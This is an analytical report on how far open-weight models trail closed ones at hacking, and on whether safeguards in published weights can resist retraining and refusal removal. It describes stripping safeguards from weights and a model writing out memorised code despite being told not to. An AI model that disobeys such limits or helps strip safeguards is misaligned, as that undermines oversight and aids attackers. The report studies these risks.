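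A stricter standard requires a model to complete the range in most of its runs. K3 completed it in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI do not name those two models, which may be newer than Mythos Preview, so the figures show how far K3 trailed the closed frontier but not exactly how far it trailed Mythos. Ten runs is also a small sample. An exact 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. The average number of steps supports the same ranking, though. K3's lag under this standard cannot be calculated because K3 had not yet met it.

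How much reliability matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 60% chance of success on each run, three runs give a 94% chance of at least one success. If it has a 10% chance, an attacker needs 22 runs to reach 90%. The extra runs take only time and money on a simulated network, but on a real one each failure could alert the defenders, so an unreliable model is at a greater disadvantage than these figures suggest.

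More attempts would help K3 much less with exploits, because it completed none. A social media post embedded in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* lists ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. If those figures are right and comparable with the institutes' own, K3's score of 32 was below all three. So in July Anthropic's restriction was still keeping this ability scarce.

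### Longer attacks and memorised code

The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on its own hardware with three sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on the simplest set, in which each task has a single well-defined objective.

The next set, CyScenarioBench, consists of attacks with several dependent stages. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of these attacks. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but never finished an attack. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models began to succeed in early 2026, so K3 followed them by several months at most. According to *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular keeps its tasks private so that they do not end up in training data.

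The hardest set uses real systems, such as mobile devices and databases, with their normal defences in place. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says that the company plants no flaws in these systems and does not tell the model where to look. K3 made progress on some tasks but completed none. Irregular thinks K3 has the basic knowledge and trails the best closed models mostly in reliability, because they are better at recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished attack.

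Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came a month after K3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular later ran the published model on 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. Irregular traces the same progression in closed models back to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

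In a separate test, Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for a finding it had already made. The model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. A model that remembers the original version of a program can spot a change by comparison, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that has been in the code from the start, so the test may overstate how well the model finds such flaws.

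Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. Tests on well-known open-source programs may therefore overstate the hacking ability of both open-weight and closed models, but they distort the measured lag only if one kind relies on memory more than the other. Cutting off a model's internet access does not solve the problem, because the model learned the code during training.

### The Vals comparisons of November 2026

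The most striking evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. It built two simulated company networks. One was reachable through a public website, and the other required the model to break into one company to reach a second. Mediafax, citing an article in Wired, reports that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The same figures appear on the-geek.ru, which describes them as averages over the two tests.

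OpenAI's lead may come entirely from the harder of the two networks, which demanded a longer attack. There, OpenAI's closed model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's model met 21 (68%). If the averages weight both networks equally, OpenAI's model would have met about 75% of the objectives in the easier network and DeepSeek's about 78%. A lead only in the longer attack would agree with Irregular's view of where closed models are still ahead, although two networks are a very small sample.

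The closed model in this comparison may not have been OpenAI's best. Mediafax calls it GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, after OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security customers. According to OpenAI, the previous generation's Daybreak Blue used the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red used a version with special cyber training that did better at finding new flaws. GPT-6 Cyber belongs to the Red tier. If Vals tested the general model, as the name suggests, its results understate how far DeepSeek trails the best closed system. Mediafax also quotes Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security company Edera, who thinks American developers may have stronger unreleased models.

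Open-weight and closed models score almost the same on another Vals AI test, *CyberBench* (2026), which covers finding and repairing bugs. In 60 of its tasks, models must produce an input that crashes a program, and in the other 56 they must fix a bug. On 5 November, GPT-6 Sol scored 78% and K3 scored 75%. With 116 tasks, a three-point difference could be due to chance.

Two features of CyberBench limit what we can infer from this. Vals counts a refusal as a failure, so a closed model's score partly reflects its safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% in its ordinary version and 75% in an entry labelled "CVP", presumably a version with fewer restrictions. The test also stops at crashing a program, which is among the lowest stages of ExploitBench, where K3 began to struggle only at higher stages. The two benchmarks' results are compatible if open-weight models have nearly caught up at triggering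 flaws but not at turning them into working attacks.

### The effect of the scaffold

All these comparisons measure models alone, but an attacker uses a model together with a scaffold. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested how far nine American and nine Chinese models could get unaided in attacking a live corporate network. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. When the firm then gave the 15th-place model a scaffold built for attacks, that model matched Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. This result covers only one model on one network, but it suggests that the lag between bare models may overstate the lag between well-equipped attackers.

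Scaffolds can also give closed models an advantage. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well AI systems find one type of flaw, which lets users of an application access records that aren't theirs. The score, F1, combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws that are reported. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two setups of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. In a Graphistry test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while a Claude Opus model in Graphistry's scaffold solved 35.

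Such results explain how some testers find no lag. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as evidence against the White House's claim that distilled models never fully match their originals. A distilled model can match its original on a particular task and setup, but that doesn't show how the best open-weight system compares with the best closed one across a whole attack.

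### What an attempt costs

Open-weight models have often been much cheaper to run than the closed models they match. UK AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, it found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Mediafax reported that an attempt at the Vals network test cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

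These figures are based on token prices. UK AISI used the developers' advertised prices for its figures, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers. Someone who runs a model privately pays for hardware instead. The comparison also depends heavily on which closed model is chosen. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, which is small and cheap, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. On CyberBench, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna cost $0.13 per test and scored 76%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.11 and scored 74%. K3 cost $2.13, more than GPT-6 Sol at $1.34.

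Closed models can be cheap too, but a low price matters more with open-weight models, because no developer can ban a user who makes thousands of attempts. One run with Opus costs $85, which would pay for about 70 runs with V4-Pro. Extra runs help with tasks that a model sometimes completes, but they help little when it always gets stuck at the same step.

### Which parts of the claim hold

Premise 1 of the argument, that dangerous capability exists in many models that no developer controls, holds for much of hacking. Anyone with suitable hardware can run models that trigger and repair software flaws about as well as most closed models, and that match the best closed models of early 2026 on short tasks. K3 and GLM-5.3 can also sometimes carry out a long attack across a simulated network once they have a foothold in it.

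The premise is much weaker for complete exploits against well-defended software and for long attacks that succeed most of the time. K3 failed at every full exploit on ExploitBench and every real system in FrontierCyber. Lambert's judgement that GLM-5.3 has reached the April level of Mythos Preview may be right, but Irregular's 3 of 13 scenarios cannot confirm it because they measure multi-stage attacks rather than exploit building. Running GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench under the institutes' conditions would be a far better test.

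If UK AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to the jump of April 2026, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November of that year. DeepSeek's results in the Vals test make that plausible for attacks on simple networks. By the same rough calculation, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's warning about breaks in the trend applies to both dates, and China's proposed export licences could push the second one back.

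## Whether small models can already do what Mythos did

If Fort's claim about small models holds, part of what Mythos Preview could do was already common in April 2026, and those dates matter less. Fort divides security work into five stages: searching a large codebase for suspicious code, recognising a flaw in a given passage, rejecting false alarms, writing a fix and building an exploit. A model can be good at one stage and poor at the next, and most of the dispute comes from tests that cover different stages.

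### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

Fort tested models on two flaws that Anthropic had showcased: a missing length check in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, and a subtle arithmetic error in OpenBSD's network code. Fort's team isolated the faulty function, added some context and asked eight models about it in a single request. The models had no tools and could not run the code. All were cheap or open-weight, but not all were small; DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters.

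All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Fort's grades on the OpenBSD flaw ranged from A+ to F. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the fix OpenBSD had adopted. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

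Fort calls this pattern jagged because skill at security work does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. Another test used harmless code that looks like a textbook flaw. GPT-OSS-20b answered correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most GPT-5.4 models got it wrong.

The prompts helped the models considerably. The OpenBSD prompt suggested what kind of arithmetic to think about, which points towards the error. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the same models would achieve searching a whole codebase without hints.

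### Rejecting false alarms

A model that called all code vulnerable would also have passed the FreeBSD test. After Fort published the results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran both versions through the models three times each and added the results on 9 April. The six models with complete results recognised the flaw in the vulnerable version every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b was also right about the corrected code in all three runs. Qwen3 32B was right in two, Mistral's Codestral in one, and GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 in none.

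Corrected code is a hard case because it differs from the flawed version by a single check, so these models may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. Even a low rate causes trouble, though, because flaws are rare. If a share π of functions is flawed, and a model flags a share s of the flawed functions and a share f of the sound ones, the share of its reports that are real is:

R = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

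Suppose 10 functions in 10,000 are flawed and a model flags all of them. If it also flags 1% of the sound functions, it produces about 100 false reports, and only about 9% of its reports are correct. If it flags 10% of the sound functions, only about 1% of its reports are correct.

A scaffold can remove many of these errors. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner in which a cheap model writes notes on each file, looks for flaws using those notes and then reviews its own findings several times. With this scanner, GPT-OSS-20b was right about the corrected FreeBSD file in all three runs. But it missed the real flaw in one of three runs, possibly because of the extra checking.

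An independent rerun was less successful. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Google's Gemma 4 31B reported 30 findings, of which one was a real defect, and missed the showcased flaw because it hallucinated a length check. When the blogger rescanned that file 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time. The blogger then added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the flagged code, which cut the 30 findings to five. It was therefore easier to recover missed flaws than to eliminate false alarms, and a person still had to check the final list.

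Outside security firms had checked 1,900 of Mythos's 23,019 candidate flaws by 22 May and judged 90.8% of those checked to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. That partly answers the complaint on Schneier on Security that false-alarm rates were missing. But Anthropic had a second Mythos agent filter the findings first and gave priority to the most severe, so the rate for unfiltered output could be quite different.

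### Searching without being told where to look

Mythos Preview had much less help than the models in Fort's first test. Carlini and colleagues gave it a whole project, a short request to find a vulnerability and the ability to run the program. The model ranked the project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and separate copies then examined them. About a thousand such runs uncovered the OpenBSD flaw and produced several dozen other findings, at a total cost of under $20,000.

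Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave models the right file but not the right function. It tested three leading closed models and two that Semgrep classes as open-source, with eight runs each and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Semgrep reports that none of them correctly found either flaw in the whole file. Claude Opus 4.6 did name the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after first reporting something else. When Semgrep supplied the function alone, Opus identified it as the source of the flaw every time and explained part of the problem.

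Besides Fort's study, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, which found much more. Vidoc tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent. Each model divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a certificate-checking flaw in the Botan cryptography library in all three runs. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly succeeded on flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

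A university test gave the critics less support. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos, along with tools to read the code. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, mostly on the FreeBSD flaw. The models often settled early on another plausible problem in the same file. The paper also reports one success in 18 for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for Kimi K2, but the identifiers its methods section lists for those two models belong to versions from mid-2025, so their results are weak evidence about 2026 models.

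The table compares what each test gave the models and how they did.

| Test | Given in advance | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview | Whole project, ability to run it | Found | Found in about 1,000 runs |
| Fort, eight models | Faulty function, context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 in full, 1 in part |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | Faulty function | 8 of 8 runs, in part | 1 of 8 in full, 7 in part |
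| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | Right file | 0 of 8 as main finding | 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 | Right file, which the model split into chunks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| David and Gervais, GPT-5.5 | Right file, tools for reading code | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Opus 4.6 failed in Semgrep's test, which gave it the whole OpenBSD file, and succeeded every time in Vidoc's, which split the file into chunks. The tests also used different prompts and scoring rules, but splitting the file probably explains much of the difference, since it makes the model look closely at every function. Splitting also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Vidoc's agents examined 42 chunks of the FreeBSD file, and Vidoc does not report how many false findings they produced in the other 41.

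The best evidence that cheap models can search code for flaws is that they have found some nobody had reported. Fort ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, mostly with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Model use for all of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100. However, the scanner's published results do not include the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found, and people had to pick out the real flaws at the end.

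O'Connor and Roccia's *Mythos*, published by the security training organisation SANS, cites a stronger result from another research team. In April that team used a mid-tier open-weight model in a purpose-built scaffold with several agents to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser, two of them critical.

### Building exploits and writing fixes

Fort's team asked models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and the models gave plausible answers, but none of them built or ran an exploit. Vidoc did not attempt one either. So neither study shows that public models matched Mythos Preview in exploiting flaws.

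Small models struggle at an earlier step, constructing an input that triggers the flaw. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested twelve setups on ten known flaws, three times each. In almost every run, the model identified the faulty function and the missing check. Runs failed when the model had to build the exact input file or learn from a rejected attempt. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved none of the tasks that separated strong setups from weak ones.

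Mythos Preview's lead was largest in complete exploits. Anthropic ran it and the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and the other two models took control of none. Cheng and colleagues report that only one model besides Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench scoreboard in May achieved arbitrary code execution. It did so for 2 of 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary scaffold.

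Mythos Preview's lead over the best public model appears smaller on another benchmark, ExploitGym, which gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The nearest rival was GPT-5.5, a large closed model, which O'Connor and Roccia put at 120. ExploitGym ran with security defences switched off, whereas ExploitBench requires models to get past Chrome's defences, and Mythos Preview's extra skill may have mattered most there.

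There is less evidence about fixes. GPT-OSS-120b's answer on OpenBSD shows that an open-weight model can propose a good fix once it has correctly analysed the flaw, but a maintainer still has to review and test the fix. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws found by Mythos and had merged 97 fixes.

### The system or the model

Fort's broader thesis is that the lasting advantage in AI security work lies in the system around the model: the way it chooses targets, checks findings and uses expert knowledge. The most direct test is to hold the model fixed and change the scaffold. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, did this on a production codebase whose flaws nobody had published, so the models could not have memorised reports of them. They replaced a minimal prompt with detailed instructions and a map of how the code's functions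 connect. The yield of flaws, weighted by severity, rose by:

- 86% for a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B
- 36% for the mid-tier open-weight model GLM-5.1
- 20% for Composer-2.5, a strong but cheap model
- 2% for GPT-5.5

A good scaffold can partly make up for a weaker model's disadvantage in finding flaws, while a leading model may need less help.

In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Mythos found 20 of 144 known access-control flaws (14%), compared with 16% for GLM-5.2 and 24% for Kimi K3. But Mythos's low score could easily come from the product around it. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw, and it scored Mythos by a different method. In the same study, the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold depending on which of three scaffolds it ran in.

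The thesis is weaker when the scaffold stays the same and the model changes. In Vidoc's setup, Opus 4.6 always found the OpenBSD flaw and GPT-5.4 never did. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 at building Firefox exploits is also far larger than any scaffold effect in these studies. The system may well matter more than the model for finding common kinds of flaw, but in the spring of 2026 the model mattered more for building exploits. Fort accepts much of this in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claiming to match Mythos at finding unknown flaws but not at writing exploits.

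The main parties also have a commercial interest. AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort considers decisive, and The Next Web reports that it advertises about ten times the cost efficiency of models such as Mythos. Vidoc and Semgrep also sell security tools. Anthropic gains if customers and governments believe that its model is exceptional, and a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder supports Schneier's suspicion that the company lacked the resources for a general release. The university test and the study of local models are useful partly because of these commercial interests, and both found a large gap between naming a suspicious function and completing the task.

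If Fort is right about finding flaws, the capability can spread even when a model is restricted. Fort published the scanner for free, so anyone can download it and connect it to an open-weight model. An attacker who needs only one usable flaw can tolerate a scanner that misses most of them, but still needs expertise, which is harder to copy, to pick the real flaw out of a long list of false ones and turn it into an exploit. O'Connor and Roccia agree with Eriksen that Mythos mainly reduced the engineering required, so restricting it withheld a shortcut from attackers who could not build such a system themselves.

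## Whether released weights can be made safe

Premise 2 is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous capability once it has spread. Two OpenAI models show how much this depends on who holds the weights. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss, the family that includes the GPT-OSS-120b model Fort later tested. If gpt-oss had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected model but could not have replaced the copies people already had. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month.

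### What a developer gives up by publishing

Most safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. UK AISI says that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the option of using these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse in users' requests | The developer cannot see what people do on their own machines |
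| Filters | The developer applies them to every request | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use them |
| Account bans | The developer can cut off a user | No account exists to ban |
| Withdrawal or repair | The developer can replace the model for everyone | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Part of the model, but users can remove them |
| Knowledge left out of training | Missing from the model | Missing until someone trains it back in |

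Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

An attacker doesn't need the skill to strip a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The framework, written jointly by Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, still recommends releasing filters alongside the weights, because filters prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

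Protection that lasts after publication has to be in the weights and hard to remove. Some researchers have tried leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Others have tried making a finished model's safeguards resistant to tampering.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested the first approach on biology. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received all the text, and for the others the team filtered out documents about dual-use biology.

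The filter began with a list of terms associated with hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. In the strictest version, the team discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents during the last phase of training and let harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

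The team then measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to what a weapons project would need. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a format that never presents the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

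Next, the team tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after the model had processed a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

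O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which many groups could afford. Obtaining the training text may be a greater obstacle. Building the test and its accompanying collection of documents cost over $200,000, and that collection is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. An attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something equivalent. This is an estimate, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data would hinder attackers.

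### When the user supplies what is missing

Filtering the training data failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave each model the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still use a text on a subject that had been filtered out of their training data. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the information.

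O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right text could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable when the attacker needs one fact from one paper, but weaker when a novice needs to find, understand and combine many papers. Human experts search the literature better than novices do, and a model trained on a subject may search it better than one that had the subject filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If the difference is large, filtering would still make a model with a search tool considerably less useful to an attacker.

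The results also may not carry over to today's largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless material. The filtered models had no training as assistants, and the test measured only factual knowledge, not the ability to help with a project.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved, and found no clear difference in biology. But halving a dataset is very different from removing nearly all of it,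 because a model can often learn a fact from the half that remains. The two results are compatible if filtering works only when it is thorough.

### Why omission suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but poorly for general tendencies, such as producing abusive language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Much hazardous biology is precise knowledge, so a developer can remove most of it and still have a model that writes, reasons and programs as well as it otherwise would.

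However, filtering does not cleanly separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary biology. When the team tested whether the filtered models still knew ordinary biology, it left out questions on virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the filtered material. A filtered model would presumably be little help to someone developing a vaccine. The experiment did not measure this loss, which society may accept, particularly if vetted scientists can use an unfiltered closed model.

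Skill at attacking software is much harder to separate from skill at writing it. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand what the code does when something goes wrong, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. A developer could leave hacking manuals and collections of exploits out of the training data, but the model would still learn from ordinary code, documentation and bug reports. Leaving those out as well would ruin it as a programming tool. Mythos Preview can hack even though Anthropic did not build it for that, which also suggests that the two skills are hard to separate. Casper and colleagues list filtering training data to prevent hacking skill as an open question, so nobody has shown that it must fail.

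OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss also suggest that hacking depends heavily on general ability. Extra training on hacking exercises improved the model's scores only slightly. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, used its tools badly or gave up on promising approaches too early. Fixing those weaknesses to make a better programming assistant will probably also improve the model's hacking.

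A newer idea is to let the model learn dual-use knowledge but confine that knowledge to parts the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, route it into separate modules during training. A developer could then publish the model without a virology module and offer the complete version to vetted researchers, which would reduce the burden on vaccine developers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives cybersecurity as another kind of knowledge a developer might want to control this way. So far, researchers have demonstrated the technique only at small scale, according to Tse and colleagues. For hacking, it faces the same difficulty as filtering, because a model that keeps its programming skill may be able to rebuild much of what the developer removed.

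### Making safeguards resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during the main training run, which is very expensive to repeat for a large model. Tamper resistance is attractive because a developer can add it to a finished model. Some methods train the model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. Others try to make the model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge so thoroughly that restoring it takes nearly as much work as teaching it from scratch.

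Results depend greatly on who does the testing. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred retraining steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many ordinary safeguards fail within dozens. Longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

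By that standard, the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* are a large improvement. But O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models, and they say other attacks would probably recover more. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, depending on the model and the attack.

Results are hard to compare because each research team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Researchers also keep proposing new methods. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), for example, aims to stop a published model from acquiring a chosen capability through later training. Given how earlier methods fared, a developer would be unwise to rely on one like this before outsiders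 have tried hard to break it.

Redistribution makes the problem worse, because once one group removes a safeguard, it can share the altered model with everyone else. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to defeat would deter most individuals, but if one group pays and 1,000 people use the result, the average cost is about $50 each. The same applies when someone trains the missing knowledge back into a filtered model and shares it. Stronger safeguards therefore help most if no group willing to share the result can afford to defeat them, or if they at least delay the first altered copy.

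### Testing the worst case before release

Testing only the version of a model that the developer intends to publish can be misleading, because users can change it after release. A model that refuses every dangerous question may look safe even though it could answer them all if a user removed its refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it.

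Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused. They then trained one version to perform as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser, and another on 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

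They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" biological capability, which its rules define as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

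OpenAI's gpt-oss did no better than o3 on any hacking test. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them at least once. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little to the existing risk.

OpenAI probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because it did not give the competing open-weight models the same training. But it may have understated what an attacker with better tools could get out of the model, because it used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets and did not try restoring the documents it had filtered out. OpenAI also designed the test, ran most of it and made the release decision, although outside groups gave feedback.

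Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. For six of the models, developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with a test of what retraining could do. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release, though some may have taken such measures without reporting them.

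Practice has changed somewhat since then. Tse and colleagues now call for worst-case tests before any frontier open-weight release. They also argue that open-weight models need a lower danger threshold, because a capability that is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one. They cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then a wider group got access, and finally Z.AI released the weights. This account comes partly from Z.AI itself, and their framework reports no worst-case test of GLM-5.3. The staged release may have given defenders some warning, but the published model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios.

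Thinking Machines, an American company, published its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company promises thorough safety testing, staged releases and research into separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It held back a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. But Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the documentation published with the model was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. Without detailed results, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer tested the versions an attacker could make by modifying the weights or only the model it published.

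### What "irreversible" covers

Premise 2 is right about existing copies, and removing the file from a hosting site only makes new copies harder to find. Published models also help developers build other models. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its model Inkling. Deleting every copy of K2.5 would not remove what Inkling learned from it.

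Z.AI cannot recall GLM-5.3, but it can still decide whether to publish a more capable successor, whatever the law requires.

That choice offers less protection if developers judge each release only by its marginal risk. Suppose each new model raises the risk of serious misuse by 5% over what is already available. Each increase looks minor, and the developer could correctly say that similar models are already available, but after 15 releases the risk has doubled (1.05^15 is about 2.1). Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

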